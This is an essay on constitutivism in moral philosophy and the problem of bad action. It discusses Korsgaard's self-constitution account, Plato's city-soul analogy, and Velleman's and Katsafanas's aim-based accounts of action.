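# The problem of defective action for constitutivist theories of agency

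## Constitutive standards and the problem of bad action

Constitutivists in moral philosophy hold that the standards governing action follow from what it is to act or to be an agent. The best-known constitutivist, Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher at Harvard, holds that even moral principles follow from the nature of action. David Velleman, Paul Katsafanas, Michael Smith and others have developed versions of the view with different starting points and, often, more modest conclusions. All constitutivists face what philosophers call the problem of bad action. People act irrationally and wickedly all the time, but if meeting the standards for action is part of what makes something an action, it is hard to see how anyone can break them.

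Schafer (2019), in *Kant*, defines constitutivism as the claim that a thing's nature explains the fundamental norms that apply to it. This definition covers any kind of thing, so it extends beyond ethics. Some philosophers explain the norms for belief by what belief is, and one could try to explain the norms of logic by what thinking is. Schafer deliberately does not require constitutivism to refute the moral sceptic, because constitutivists disagree about how much such explanations can achieve. Korsgaard expects them to achieve a great deal, which is why the problem of bad action is most serious for her view.

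### Houses and ladders

A constitutive standard applies to a thing because of the kind of thing it is. A house, for example, is organised to give people shelter, so it should have walls and a roof and keep out the weather. A leaking roof makes it a worse house, and no further principle is needed to justify that judgement. Korsgaard (2008), in *Introduction to The Constitution of Agency*, points out that constitutive standards both describe what a kind of thing is and give grounds for criticising a poor example of it.

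Many other standards apply to houses. In *Teleology and Normativity*, Silverstein (2016) imagines a house painted fluorescent purple. Its ugliness makes it a bad house in one sense, but that complaint comes from taste, and the owner can ask why taste should matter. The complaint about the roof is harder to dismiss. Silverstein illustrates the difference with a ladder. It should have sides to hold the rungs, and rungs so that someone can climb it. If someone asks why it should be climbable, the answer is that climbing is what a ladder is for, and a person who still wants a reason has not understood what ladders are. Korsgaard reserves the word "defect" for failures to meet this kind of standard, so a defective action is one that counts as an action but falls short of the standards for action. An action that merely breaks a parking regulation need not be defective in this sense.

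The standard also binds the builder. As Garnett (2011) explains in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical review of Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution*, anyone trying to build a house is already trying to build something that gives shelter, so if the result lets in the rain, she has failed at her own project. Korsgaard thinks that when people act, they relate to themselves roughly as the builder relates to the house, because they make themselves into agents by what they choose.

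### Why anyone would want this for action

Suppose Allen wants to murder his uncle. He would gain revenge and an inheritance, he has no scruples, and he is confident that nobody will catch him. Katsafanas (2018) uses this case in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* to show a problem for each of two familiar theories of reasons. If a person's reasons all depend on what that person wants, Allen seems to have no reason to spare his uncle, yet most people think he does. If his reason comes from a moral fact that holds whatever anyone wants, defenders of this view must explain what sort of fact that could be (J. L. Mackie thought it would be unlike anything else in the universe) and how it could motivate a man like Allen.

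Constitutivists try to find a position between these. They tie the reason to something Allen has simply because he is an agent, and which he therefore shares with everyone else who acts. That would give universal reasons without independent moral facts. It would also give a short answer to the question "why should I comply?". If a driver asks why she should keep to the speed limit, the usual answers are fines and accidents, which are outside driving and which she may not care about. But a chess player who asks why he should care about taking his opponent's queen can be answered from within chess, since someone who makes no effort towards checkmate is not really playing.

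Chess players can stop playing, however, and the rules bind them only while they play. If action were like that, its standards would bind only people who cared to act. Korsgaard replies that nobody can avoid acting, because a person who resolves to do nothing has made a choice, and doing nothing is then her action. Korsgaard calls acting our "plight" and concludes that its standards bind unconditionally.

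Critics have questioned whether anyone has to be an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a slacker who drifts about without aims and cheerfully admits that what he does is less than action. David Enoch asks a similar question about "shmagents", beings who behave much as agents do but are not subject to the standards of agency. Even if Korsgaard can answer these objections, the problem of bad action remains. In one respect her success would make it worse, because if nobody can avoid acting, and every action meets the standards for action, then everybody always acts well.

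### Action, maxims and the two imperatives

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) holds that a movement is an action, rather than a mere event, when it comes from the person as a whole. Sneezes therefore don't count as actions, and neither do movements that a single impulse produces while the person, in effect, only looks on. An agent is a being that can act in this sense. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, and it includes both the act and its purpose, as in "I will exercise in order to be healthy".

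The hypothetical imperative requires one to take the necessary means to one's ends or give up those ends. The categorical imperative, in Korsgaard's usage, requires one to act only on maxims one can will as universal laws. The moral law is stronger because it permits only maxims that all rational beings could act on together as members of a workable scheme of cooperation.

Garnett distinguishes the categorical imperative from the moral law, two things that many readers of Kant conflate. On his reading of Korsgaard, willing a maxim as a universal law only means regarding the act as worth doing for that end in every relevantly similar situation, which is close to acting for what one takes to be a reason. A man who avenges every slight because he treats each one as a reason for revenge could meet this standard. He would find the moral law much harder to meet, since people who all lived by his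 maxim would not have much of a cooperative system. So even if every agent must follow the categorical imperative, more argument is needed to show that every agent must be moral.

Korsgaard derives both the hypothetical and the categorical imperative from the idea that to act is to make oneself the cause of some end. To be the *cause* of the end, a person has to take means that will bring it about, which yields the hypothetical imperative. For *herself* to be the cause, the movement must come from her and not merely from a desire in her. Korsgaard argues that this requires a principle for choosing among desires, and that the principle must be universal in form. Garnett doubts that last step. He asks why a person could not commit herself fully to one particular desire on a single occasion and still be acting.

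In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) still treats the two imperatives as equals, both constitutive of willed action. She adds that not every attempt at willing meets the standards of willing. The problem of bad action raises the question of whether a constitutivist is entitled to that claim.

### The argument

Garnett sets out the objection in a form that a short list can capture. "Practical reason" here means reasoning about what to do.

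1. The principles of practical reason are constitutive standards of action.
2. If a standard is constitutive of action, then whatever breaks it is not an action.
3. So nothing that breaks the principles of practical reason is an action, and bad action is impossible.
4. But bad action occurs.
5. So the principles of practical reason are not constitutive standards of action.

Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with an example from Peter Railton. If a chemist tests a piece of metal and finds that its atomic number is 82, she has discovered that it is lead, not that it is defective gold, since gold has atomic number 79. Railton was writing about a person who forms beliefs without aiming at the truth, but Lindeman (2017), in *Constitutivism Without Normative Thresholds*, treats the difficulty as general. If acting on universal maxims is to action as atomic number is to gold, then a person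 who fails to do so has not acted at all, and so has not acted badly.

This would misdescribe human life, and it would also defeat Korsgaard's purpose in offering the theory, which was to give the wrongdoer a criticism he could not brush aside. If he has broken the standards of agency, he is not an agent, so he cannot be criticized as one. One can still call him "not one of us", but as Railton says in a remark Silverstein quotes, "this is xenophobia, not criticism". Korsgaard sees the danger herself. If a thing that fails the standard is not one of its kind, she remarks, this explains "rather too well" why it must meet the standard, since it seems to leave no room for bad members of the kind.

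But the argument must be wrong somewhere, or at least prove less than it seems to, because the same reasoning would rule out bad houses. Giving shelter is constitutive of houses, so anything that gave poor shelter, such as a leaking building, would not be a house. The weak point is the inference that a constitutive standard cannot be violated. A thing is gold because it *has* a certain atomic number, but a constitutivist can say that a movement is an action because it is *subject to* certain standards, whether or not it meets them. Luca Ferrero's entry in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes the general constitutivist response in these terms.

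That solves the problem only if we can explain why a movement is subject to a standard it does not meet. For a house, the builder's purpose or the remaining walls can explain this. It is much less obvious what explains it for an action, and the comparison with houses alone does not answer that question.

Any answer has to satisfy a condition that Lindeman calls violability, which is that a standard can apply to a thing that doesn't meet it. More exactly, the fact that a norm applies to something and requires a certain feature must not entail, either logically or metaphysically, that the thing has the feature. A sound roof satisfies this condition as a standard for houses, whereas the atomic number of gold does not satisfy it as a standard for gold. Violability is a modest demand, since a standard could satisfy it even if nobody ever fell short. A related and more disputed claim, the error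 constraint, is that a principle governs an agent only if it can in some sense be broken.

### The muddler, the false promiser and the swindler

"Bad action" covers at least three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Some action is ineffective or irrational. A man makes health his end and knows that he will have to exercise, but he spends the year on the sofa without giving up that end. He is doing badly by the standard of the hypothetical imperative, whatever one thinks of his morals. Other action is immoral. A woman who is short of money promises to repay a loan without intending to; she may hate doing it and partly want to stop. And some immoral action is skilful and wholehearted. A swindler spends ten years on a fraud, chooses his means carefully, corrects his mistakes and never doubts that the fraud is worth doing.

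An answer that works for the man on the sofa may fail for the swindler. The man on the sofa is at odds with himself, so we naturally think of him as acting, but poorly, much as a house with a leaking roof shelters poorly. The swindler has no such conflict, follows the hypothetical imperative better than most honest people, and seems to own his actions as fully as anyone does. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, objects to Korsgaard that people who do evil often reflect carefully on their plans and may be well unified as agents. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, likewise argues that Korsgaard's account does not adequately address evil.

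A constitutivist could insist that the swindler is disordered somewhere below the surface, but she would have to show this. Or she could drop morality from the standards of action and keep only the means-end part. Candace Vogler, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses, thinks that a person can be reasonably vicious, so that even extreme immorality need not involve irrationality. Such a view easily explains how the swindler manages to act, but it also implies that nothing in the nature of action gives Allen a reason to leave his uncle alone. The swindler is also the closest human analogue of the agent in Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its ultimate goals could be.

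### Too tight or too loose

Lindeman says that the connection between a kind and its norms must be tight enough to explain the norms but loose enough to allow for defects. Such a connection is surprisingly hard to find.

Silverstein argues that Korsgaard has not shown how an action can fail a constitutive standard and still be an action. She says that good actions constitute their agents well and bad actions constitute them badly. If "well" just means "successfully", then a person who constitutes herself badly has not constituted herself as an agent, and so has not acted. If "well" refers to some further standard, then bad action is possible, but the standard that makes it bad is not constitutive of action and needs its own justification. The constitutivist then still has to answer the owner of the purple house, who wanted to know why he should care. The dilemma is strong if constituting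 oneself is all or nothing. Korsgaard says that it comes in degrees, and much of the dispute about her view is over whether it can.

Loosening the link between acting and meeting the standards creates a different problem. If a movement counts as an action because it is subject to the standards, however badly it meets them, then, as Ferrero observes in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, there might be maximally defective actions, which violate the standards as thoroughly as possible and are still actions. Korsgaard's answer to "why should I comply?" drew part of its force from the risk of failing to act at all, just as someone who builds badly enough fails to produce a house. Without that risk, the authority of the standard has to come from somewhere else. Perhaps it can come from the agent's commitment to the standard, which leaves her open to criticism on her own terms even if she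 will remain an agent whatever she does. But then the commitment needs explaining, and the swindler will deny that he has it.

Chess illustrates the difficulty. According to Ferrero, a player who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess, whereas a player who blunders into checkmate has played chess badly. Players must follow the rook rule to be playing chess at all, so no move within the game can break it. A player who ignores good strategy, which is easy to do, is still playing. Korsgaard needs the principles of practical reason to bind agents as the rook rule binds players, while leaving as much room for failure as strategy does.

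Answers to the problem of bad action fall into five families. Korsgaard holds that action comes in degrees, and that bad actions unify their agents less than good ones do. Velleman and others define action by what it aims at, so an action can miss its aim and still be an action. Lindeman looks for kinds whose members need not meet their standards even to a minimal degree. Pauer-Studer makes the categorical imperative constitutive of the practice of morality and of moral agency, but not of agency as such. Douglas Lavin questions the objection's assumption that a principle has no authority over an agent who cannot break it.

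## Korsgaard: bad actions unify their agent less

Korsgaard accepts that a movement that completely broke the standards of action would not be an action, but she denies that bad actions go that far. Whether her answer in *Self-Constitution* (2009) solves the problem depends on what making oneself into an agent involves and why she thinks it requires principles.

### Efficacy and autonomy

Korsgaard argues that making oneself the cause of an end requires efficacy, which goes with the hypothetical imperative, and autonomy, which goes with the categorical imperative. The man who makes health his end but stays on the sofa falls short in efficacy. Autonomy is harder to picture because it is difficult to say what the person herself is, if she is not one more force at work inside her.

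Korsgaard (2022) approaches this through what she calls the Combat Model of the mind, on which reason and passion fight for control of a person. In *Autoconstitución en la ética de Platón y Kant*, the Spanish translation of a 1999 article, she objects that the model leaves the person out. If we say that passion overcame the person when passion wins, we should also say that reason overcame her when reason wins. We could add the person as a referee who decides which side to back, but she would need some basis for deciding. If she weighs the merits of the two sides, she has already sided with reason, and it becomes a mystery how she could ever choose passion.

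Korsgaard's own account starts from self-consciousness. A giraffe with an impulse to run simply runs, but a human being also notices the impulse and can ask whether to act on it. Once she asks, the impulse no longer settles the matter, and she needs a principle to decide by. The principle has to be her own, since she would need a reason to accept one from outside. Korsgaard describes this choice as pulling oneself together. Self-consciousness has divided the person into an impulse and a part that must decide what to do about it, and by deciding she becomes one agent again.

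Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, raises a puzzle about this. If an action creates the self, the first action should complete it, leaving nothing for later actions to create. The solution is that self-constitution is as much upkeep as creation. Korsgaard borrows from Aristotle the idea that a giraffe's function is to be a giraffe and to remain one by living a giraffe's life. She thinks that people likewise maintain themselves as agents by acting. This already helps a little with the problem of bad action, because something can be poorly maintained for a long time before it falls apart.

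### The argument against particularistic willing

Korsgaard still needs to show that the agent's principle must be universal. She argues for this by asking what willing without universality would be like. A particularistic willer adopts a maxim for the present occasion only. The maxim has no implications for any other occasion, however similar, and he can discard it afterwards without needing a reason to change his mind.

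This condition is more extreme than it sounds. Someone who adopts a new maxim every day may still be willing universally, since each day may differ in ways that matter and a universal maxim can be as specific as one likes. Someone who expects to revise her maxims may also be willing universally. Korsgaard imagines a person who becomes a doctor because she wants to be one. If everybody had that wish and acted on it, the economy would collapse, so her maxim needs the further condition that society needs doctors. Korsgaard calls a maxim "provisionally universal" if the agent takes it to cover every case of its kind unless there is a good reason why not, and is ready to revise it when she finds an exception. We treat everyday causal laws the same way. When a match fails to light, we look for a cause, such as a gust of wind, rather than give up the law that striking matches lights them.

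In this argument, "incentives" are the desires and attractions that prompt a person to act. The middle steps follow Garnett's reconstruction.

1. To regard herself as the cause of what she does, a person must identify with the principle on which she chooses.
2. So a being that identifies only with its incentives, and with no principle of choice, is not an agent.
3. A particularistic willer identifies only with his incentives.
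4. So a particularistic willer is not an agent, and anyone who wills at all wills universally.

Korsgaard supports the opening step with an example of conflicting desires. Suppose a person wants to do two incompatible things, has a principle that favours one of them, and acts on that principle. She regards the choice as hers. If she did not identify with the principle, it would be a third force in her that happened to decide the outcome, and she would only be watching the conflict.

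The particularistic willer cannot tell himself that he is acting on a desire because he feels like it, since "I shall do whatever I feel like doing" is already a universal principle, and he has none. At each moment his whole will is a single incentive, which is then replaced by another that has no connection to it. Korsgaard concludes that he is "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses" rather than one person. Pauer-Studer reports that Korsgaard draws a parallel with logic, where somebody who rejected the most basic rules of inference would have a jumble of separate beliefs and could not use them to think.

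Garnett doubts that the agent has to identify with a principle. He agrees that a person may stand back from her desires, but says she could then identify with a higher-order incentive, meaning a desire about which of her desires to act on. Such a desire need not feel like a third force, because to identify with it just is to experience it as one's own.

Korsgaard could answer that this person has stopped reflecting too soon. If she kept reflecting, she would see her higher-order desire as one more thing that had happened to her, and would have to ask whether to endorse it. But Garnett points out that the same applies to any principle. A person can stand back from her commitment to a principle, see it as another force at work in her, and look for a further principle to justify it, and so on without end. Korsgaard thinks this regress stops at principles that are constitutive of choosing. She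 may be right, but she cannot assume so here, because the argument against particularistic willing is supposed to prove that there are such principles. In practice, Garnett says, most of us stop reflecting when we have to act, and act on whatever we then identify with.

Garnett also asks why an agent must identify with something general. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a mother who is torn over giving up her child for adoption. She concludes that the reasons favour adoption, but when it is time to sign the papers, she finds that she cannot. She sides with her desire to keep the child, though she has not changed her mind about the reasons. Her decision expresses her character as deeply as any decision could. Yet she need not wish that other mothers would act on such desires, or that she herself would do so with some future child. Garnett sees no reason to deny that she acts.

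Korsgaard considers something like this in a footnote, where the particularistic willer might keep himself distinct from his incentives by saying of each one, as it comes, "I am the one who acts on that". She replies that he would only be "mentally pointing". He cannot think of the incentive as an example of any type, so "that" can only refer to the incentive he is acting on now, and he is thinking only that he is acting on what he is acting on. Garnett answers that a person can think of a thing as one of a type and still want only that thing. A small child knows that his blanket is a blanket, but he will not accept another, even one exactly like it. Frankfurt's mother could relate to her desire in the same way.

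One could defend Korsgaard by asking what the mother would do if somebody brought the same papers back the next morning, with nothing changed. If she would refuse again, and would think she had betrayed something by signing, then her will applies beyond the single occasion, and a maxim as specific as "I will not sign away this child" would express it. If she had no view about the next morning, it would be less clear that the first refusal was hers. But this defence keeps universality by making it as easy to achieve as it was for the man who avenges every slight.

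### The city and the soul

Korsgaard takes her picture of a unified agent from Plato's *Republic*. Early in the dialogue, Socrates argues that a gang of thieves who were unjust to one another could not carry out even an unjust plan. He says injustice must have the same effect inside one person, so a completely unjust person could achieve nothing. His audience is dissatisfied, and Korsgaard sympathises, since we seem to see unjust people achieving things everywhere. Socrates then tries to explain the claim by comparing the soul to a city.

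The city has rulers who decide, auxiliaries (soldiers and police) who enforce the decisions, and farmers, craftsmen and merchants who provide for everyone's needs. The soul has reason, appetite and spirit, the part that shows itself in anger and indignation. Korsgaard reads the three parts as three stages of a deliberate action. Appetite makes a proposal, reason accepts or rejects it, and spirit carries out the decision despite pleasure, pain or fear. All three are at work even when there is no conflict. When a thirsty person drinks, for example, her reason has accepted appetite's proposal to drink.

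A constitution makes the parts into one agent. It is a set of roles and procedures under which one part can act for the whole. In Garnett's example, a Canadian political pundit who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology speaks only as a private individual. When the Minister of Foreign Affairs makes the same demand, it is Canada's demand, because Canada's constitution gives the minister that role. Similarly, when a person reflects on a desire and decides to act on it, the action belongs to her and not only to the desire. Her reason settles the matter because that is its role in her constitution, not because it is her true self or has overpowered her desires. She identifies with the whole constitution, and this is how Korsgaard hopes to find the agent that the Combat Model left out.

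For Plato, justice consists in each part of a city or soul doing its own work. A president who goes to war without the congressional approval the constitution requires takes over a role that belongs to others, and appetite does something similar when it takes over from reason. If this goes far enough, it leads to civil war, in which factions can still act but the city cannot. It seems to follow that an unjust soul cannot act either, and that what look like an unjust person's actions are only the effects of forces inside him. Korsgaard finds the same difficulty in Kant, who identifies free action with action under the categorical imperative and so seems to turn wrongdoing into something that happens to the wrongdoer.

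### Harriet and the wrong law

Korsgaard responds that a city can be less than just without being in a civil war. If a legislature follows every procedure in passing an unjust law, and the highest court upholds it, it is still the law, and the city has still acted. Likewise, a jury's acquittal stands even if new evidence shows that the defendant was guilty. Korsgaard explains that a group needs some procedures to act together at all, and it would not really have them if its members set them aside whenever they disliked the result. So a city's action can be proper in form but unjust in substance, and she thinks the same is true of a person's.

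Korsgaard gives the example of Harriet, who lets another person's will govern her own and is named after the impressionable Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Harriet lives in a modern democracy with all her rights intact, and she has a normal capacity for reflection. But whenever she has an important decision to make, she asks Emma what to do and then does it. Nobody forces her, and Emma does not cause her actions in the way a push would, so the choices are Harriet's. They are still defective as choices because she takes the law for them from somebody else. It helps Korsgaard's case that Harriet does this because she is afraid to think for herself.

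Korsgaard uses Harriet to explain what Kant thought was wrong with acting from self-love. As she reads Kant, the self-loving person follows his desires as Harriet follows Emma, without having reflected on his reasons and concluded that he ought to do whatever he wants. He is "heteronomous", meaning that he takes his law from outside himself, but we can still hold him responsible because he has let himself be led.

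Other people give themselves a law, but the wrong one. Korsgaard returns to Plato, who distinguishes five ways of governing a soul and names each after a kind of city. The good one is aristocracy, in which reason rules for the good of the whole. The just person asks whether each action will preserve the harmony among the parts of her soul, and Korsgaard takes this to mean that she acts on the principle of keeping herself one agent. In the other four, something other than reason rules, and each is worse than the one before.

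The *timocratic* person lives by honour. He loves the look of goodness almost as if it were goodness itself, and this mostly serves him well, because what is right is usually also honourable. But suppose he is fighting for his city and surrender has become the best thing for it. He may be so attached to the glamour of fighting that he cannot surrender.

Under *oligarchy*, the ruling principle is prudence. The oligarchic person is cautious, attends to necessary desires and to money, and suppresses his more luxurious desires because they are unprofitable. These desires remain in him like a discontented working class under a rich elite, and Socrates says that such a man is really two people. A strong enough temptation can make him lose control. Several philosophers have objected to Korsgaard that a rational egoist, who aims to satisfy his interests as fully as possible over his whole life, would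 not have this weakness. She admits that if they are right, a person can constitute himself on an egoistic principle. She replies by questioning whether anyone can state a coherent principle of rational egoism, and leaves that argument to another essay.

The *democratic* person treats all his desires as equals and acts on whichever one comes along, as if he had drawn it by lot. Korsgaard thinks he governs himself only in a minimal, formal sense, and she illustrates this with the story of Jeremy.

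Jeremy, a college student, sits down one evening to study for an exam, but he is too restless to concentrate and goes out for some air. He has hardly started walking when an interesting title at a bookshop catches his eye. He goes in to look for the book, but before he finds it he meets his friend Neil, who is going to the bar next door with some others. Jeremy decides he has time for one beer. While he waits for it, the noise gives him a headache, so he leaves without drinking anything. When he gets home his head hurts too much for him to study, and he has finished none of the things he set out to do that evening.

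Korsgaard concedes that this was bad luck, and that on another evening Jeremy's impulses might have fitted together. But she argues that he has no way of making them fit, so whether he achieves anything depends on what he happens to want next.

Garnett is not convinced that Jeremy has broken either imperative. The hypothetical imperative allows him to give up an end, and he does so each time he finds something he wants more. He also always follows a universal principle, which is to act on his strongest current desire. A just person could have the same evening, too. If the book were a rare edition that Jeremy had long wanted to give his father, and he were in love with Neil, every decision he made would be a sensible attempt to balance three things he cares about, and he would still come home with nothing.

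This shows that a wasted evening does not prove that a soul is divided, but it does not fully answer Korsgaard. The Jeremy who is in love with Neil still has his three projects the next morning and can plan better. The original Jeremy has nothing to plan for, because he gave up each end as soon as another desire grew stronger. He lacks a lasting commitment to any particular end. But Korsgaard cannot make this lack the general mark of a bad soul, because the worst soul on Plato's list has more lasting commitment than any of the others.

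The *tyrannical* soul grows out of the chaos of the democratic one. A single overmastering desire makes everything else in the person serve it. Garnett imagines a man who pursues power and lets nothing distract him. Plato thought of tyranny as a kind of madness, and Korsgaard compares the tyrant to a psychotic who can organise his whole life around a delusion, but only by losing his grip on reality. She does not claim that the tyrant is in danger of falling apart. She says that this is only a sketch, and that her account is incomplete until somebody explains why a person cannot successfully unify himself in this way. The gap is large, because anyone who wants to use her theory against a skilful and single-minded wrongdoer will need that explanation.

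### Cracks in the house

Korsgaard can now explain how an action can be defective and still be an action. Someone who lives by honour, prudence or the desire of the moment governs himself by a principle, so his actions are his own. But the principle keeps him unified only in favourable circumstances. Similarly, a house with a cracked wall may stand for decades if the ground doesn't move, and it remains a house until it can no longer shelter anybody. On this view action also comes in degrees, from the just person, who stays unified in all circumstances, through people with progressively worse constitutions, to the particularistic willer, who does not act at all.

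Chappell remarks that people learn to read gradually, so nobody can name the day she became able to, and thinks that the ability to act on principle develops in the same way. This makes it plausible that the capacity to act comes in degrees. But Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that a competent adult acts less completely when she acts badly.

The argument against particularistic willing does not easily support this. Garnett observes that the argument offers two possibilities, identifying with a principle of choice or with one's incentives, and no obvious middle ground. All five of Plato's characters identify with a principle. "I will always do what is honourable" is as universal in form as anything the just person could say. So the bad constitutions meet the categorical imperative in Korsgaard's undemanding sense, and their defect must lie in how well each principle holds the person together,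 though Garnett suspects that "unity" changes its meaning at this point. Pauer-Studer objects that if Korsgaard means something more demanding by the categorical imperative, and it is the law of every autonomous will, then an autonomous person has no other law to adopt and so cannot adopt the wrong one.

The image of the cracks may survive this, because one can test a principle by asking what would happen to a person who lived by it if his luck changed. The answer differs for honour, prudence and the desire of the moment, as an account in terms of degrees requires. Tyranny is the exception, for the reason Korsgaard herself gives.

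### Why comply, if a bad action is still an action?

Korsgaard allows that bad action is possible, but this seems to weaken her position. If the oligarch manages to act, he might wonder why he should want a better constitution. She raises this question on his behalf, pointing out that he holds together most of the time, gets things done, and saves a good deal of money.

Her reply draws on a challenge in Plato's *Republic*. Glaucon asks Socrates to show that justice is better than injustice even for a just person whom everyone believes to be unjust, and who is whipped, racked and blinded for it. Korsgaard thinks the demand is fair, because choosing to be just means choosing to do the just thing even then. Nobody can commit herself to being just *unless things get difficult*. A woman who breaks on the rack and reveals where a fugitive is hiding may have been committed to justice all along,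 and have tried and failed to keep her commitment. But she could not have decided beforehand to be a just person who gives way under torture. If she had, and then held out, we would have to say, absurdly, that she had failed to keep her commitment.

Korsgaard applies the same reasoning to the oligarch. Since his constitution holds only in favourable conditions, deciding to be an oligarch would mean committing to remain one person only as long as those conditions last. If they end and he doesn't fall apart, he has broken his commitment, and if he does fall apart, nobody is left who could have kept it. She concludes that the just constitution is the only one a person can choose, although people can *have* the others.

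The argument works well against anyone who plans to fall apart, but the oligarch probably doesn't plan to. He chooses to live prudently and accepts a risk that he will one day lose control. Similarly, a builder who uses cheap timber accepts a risk without deciding to build a house that will collapse. Korsgaard can fairly say that the oligarch is careless about something he needs for all his projects, including making money. That is a serious criticism, but it still allows that a person can choose a bad constitution.

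Korsgaard has another defense of the standards' authority that does not depend on showing that nobody can choose a bad constitution. She compares the agent to the builder, who fails at her own project when the rain comes in. Korsgaard says that building a bad house is the same activity as building a good one, done badly. Likewise, someone who chooses badly is engaged in the same activity as someone who chooses well, self-constitution, but is doing it badly. If he does it badly enough, he will produce no action at all, so Korsgaard is committed to a minimum that every action must meet.

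Chappell worries that this gives people the wrong reason for acting well. A decent person who is asked why she gives to famine relief will say that she wants to help the starving. It would be odd and rather self-absorbed to answer that she is constituting herself. But both answers can be true, because helping the starving is her end, while self-constitution is what she does in adopting any end.

How much authority this gives to *morality* is a separate question. In the 1999 article Korsgaard defends only the formal standards, and Plato gives little argument for moving from them to ordinary moral requirements. When Socrates asks whether the just person he has described would embezzle deposits or betray his friends, Glaucon says of course not, and Korsgaard notes that we never learn exactly why Glaucon is so sure.

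If such an argument is available, the woman who makes a false promise to get a loan cannot answer Korsgaard the way the owner of the purple house answered his critics, by saying that he had never cared about good taste. When she decided to make the promise, she was already trying to make the decision her own, and Korsgaard criticises her for doing that badly.

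## Action defined by its aim rather than its success

On Korsgaard's account, a person has to unify herself to some degree before she counts as acting. David Velleman and Paul Katsafanas start instead from the person's aim. They think a movement is an action because the person making it has a particular aim, and people often fail to achieve their aims. If so, an action could fail badly by the standard for actions and still be fully an action.

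### Belief and truth

The model for this idea is belief. Many philosophers hold that belief aims at truth without concluding that false beliefs are impossible. As Silverstein points out, a false belief is fully a belief and yet altogether incorrect. Korsgaard's account does not allow an action to be both fully an action and altogether incorrect.

In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) explains the aim of belief by comparing believing with assuming and imagining. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that it is raining, someone who imagines it, and someone who believes it all treat "it is raining" as true, but only the believer does so in earnest. The believer is inclined to go by what seems true, and someone with no such inclination on a topic has no beliefs about it. Since everyone who has beliefs has this inclination, reasons for belief apply to all of them.

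Velleman hopes to find an inclination that separates agents from everything else in the same way. It would give reasons to every agent, including Allen, the man who wants to murder his uncle. But the inclination must have a definite object, and doing whatever one has most reason to do is too indefinite. It is like telling players that the object of a game is to win without saying what counts as winning, which leaves them with nothing to try for.

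On Katsafanas's general definition, an activity has a constitutive aim if every instance of it has that aim, and having the aim is part of what makes something an instance of the activity. He adds a principle he calls Success, which is that aiming at something makes it a standard of success for what you are doing and gives you reasons. The reply to the problem of bad action is that a movement with the constitutive aim is an action even if it fails to achieve that aim, and the failure makes it a bad action.

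Someone might object that people sometimes play chess to lose, perhaps to a child. Katsafanas replies that they are playing a more complicated version of the game, in which a further aim overrides checkmate. He admits that action is a harder case than chess, since it isn't obvious what aim brushing one's teeth, robbing a shop and flying to Chicago could all share.

### Why the aim cannot be autonomy

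Velleman first proposed that action aims at autonomy, which is roughly governing one's own behaviour. He also thought that a movement had to be autonomous to be an action at all. Clark (2001), in *Velleman's Autonomism*, objected that every action would then achieve its aim, as Lindeman summarises the argument. If all reasons for action come from that aim, no reason can count against any action, and nobody can rationally criticise anything that anyone does.

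Velleman gave up the proposal that action aims at autonomy. He wrote in a note that if autonomy were the aim, every action "would turn out to be a success". According to Silverstein, Velleman credited Korsgaard with publicly daring him to put the idea forward.

One could try to rescue it by saying that autonomy comes in degrees and that action requires only some of it. Clark considered this too, and thought that the aim of having enough autonomy to count as acting could not serve as a standard for assessing actions. Suppose a movement needs 30 points of autonomy out of 100 to be an action. If agents, simply by acting, aim only to reach 30, then an action with 35 points and an action with 95 both fully achieve the aim, and the aim gives us no grounds for preferring one to the other.

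A defender could say that agents really aim at 100 points. We could then rank the two actions, but we would need to explain why everyone who acts has the higher aim. The fact that they are acting doesn't explain this, since 30 points are enough to count as acting.

### Knowing what one is doing

Velleman's new proposal is that action aims at self-understanding, meaning knowledge of what one is doing. As Katsafanas sets out the argument, it begins with Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that people who do something intentionally know what they are doing without having to watch themselves. For example, a woman walking to her office doesn't infer from the movements of her feet that she is on her way there.

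Velleman argues that people have a standing desire to know what they are doing. This desire leads them to form expectations about what they will do next, and they tend to act as expected because otherwise they would not understand themselves. A woman who wants coffee and expects to pour a cup would be baffled if she poured the whole pot down the sink. When she pours the cup, she knows what she is doing without having to observe it, because the expectation came first and helped to produce the behaviour. Velleman concludes that this desire contributes to every intentional action and is part of what makes it an action.

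Velleman contrasts this with a story from Freud, which Lindeman retells. Freud knocked an inkstand off his desk and realised only afterwards that he had wanted a new one and expected his sister to buy it for him. On Velleman's view, Freud did not act, because although his wish and his belief produced the movement, he was unaware at the time that it had a purpose.

This aim leaves more room for failure. A person can act for a reason that fits badly with her character and wonder what she is doing. She has still acted, but she understands her action poorly, and Velleman thinks that a better reason is one that would have helped her understand it better.

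Flummer, in *Alien Attributions and the Possibility of Missing the Mark*, argues that Clark's objection still works against the new aim. Its second step might work because every action involves a minimum of self-understanding. Freud had no grasp of what he was doing and therefore did not act, so a person who does act must have some grasp of it. This is also why Lindeman thinks that Velleman still relies on a minimum standard. To grade actions above the minimum, Velleman has to show that every agent wants more than the minimum. Katsafanas doubts that he has. The argument supports a desire for some knowledge of what one is doing, but Velleman needs a desire for as much as possible. Someone can want to know about the Second World War, for example, and be content with a popular history.

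### The shack and the stone house

Katsafanas thinks that the same standards can determine both what counts as a house and what makes a house excellent. In a passage from his 2013 book that Lindeman quotes, he compares a plywood shack, which will rot in a few years, with a stone house that will last for centuries. The shack meets the standards well enough to be a house, and the stone house meets the same standards much better. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that a standard for belonging to a kind can't also be used to rank its members.

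Defining action by its aim does not determine how good a house a builder must aim to build, however. Katsafanas acknowledges this, saying that a builder must aim at a good house if "good" means at or above the cut-off for being a house. A man who sets out to build a shack and builds one has therefore done everything that building a house committed him to. He can agree that a stone house would be better and still build the shack. Korsgaard's comparison between agents and builders was persuasive because we imagined a builder who wanted to keep the rain out and failed, whereas this builder is content with a house that leaks a little.

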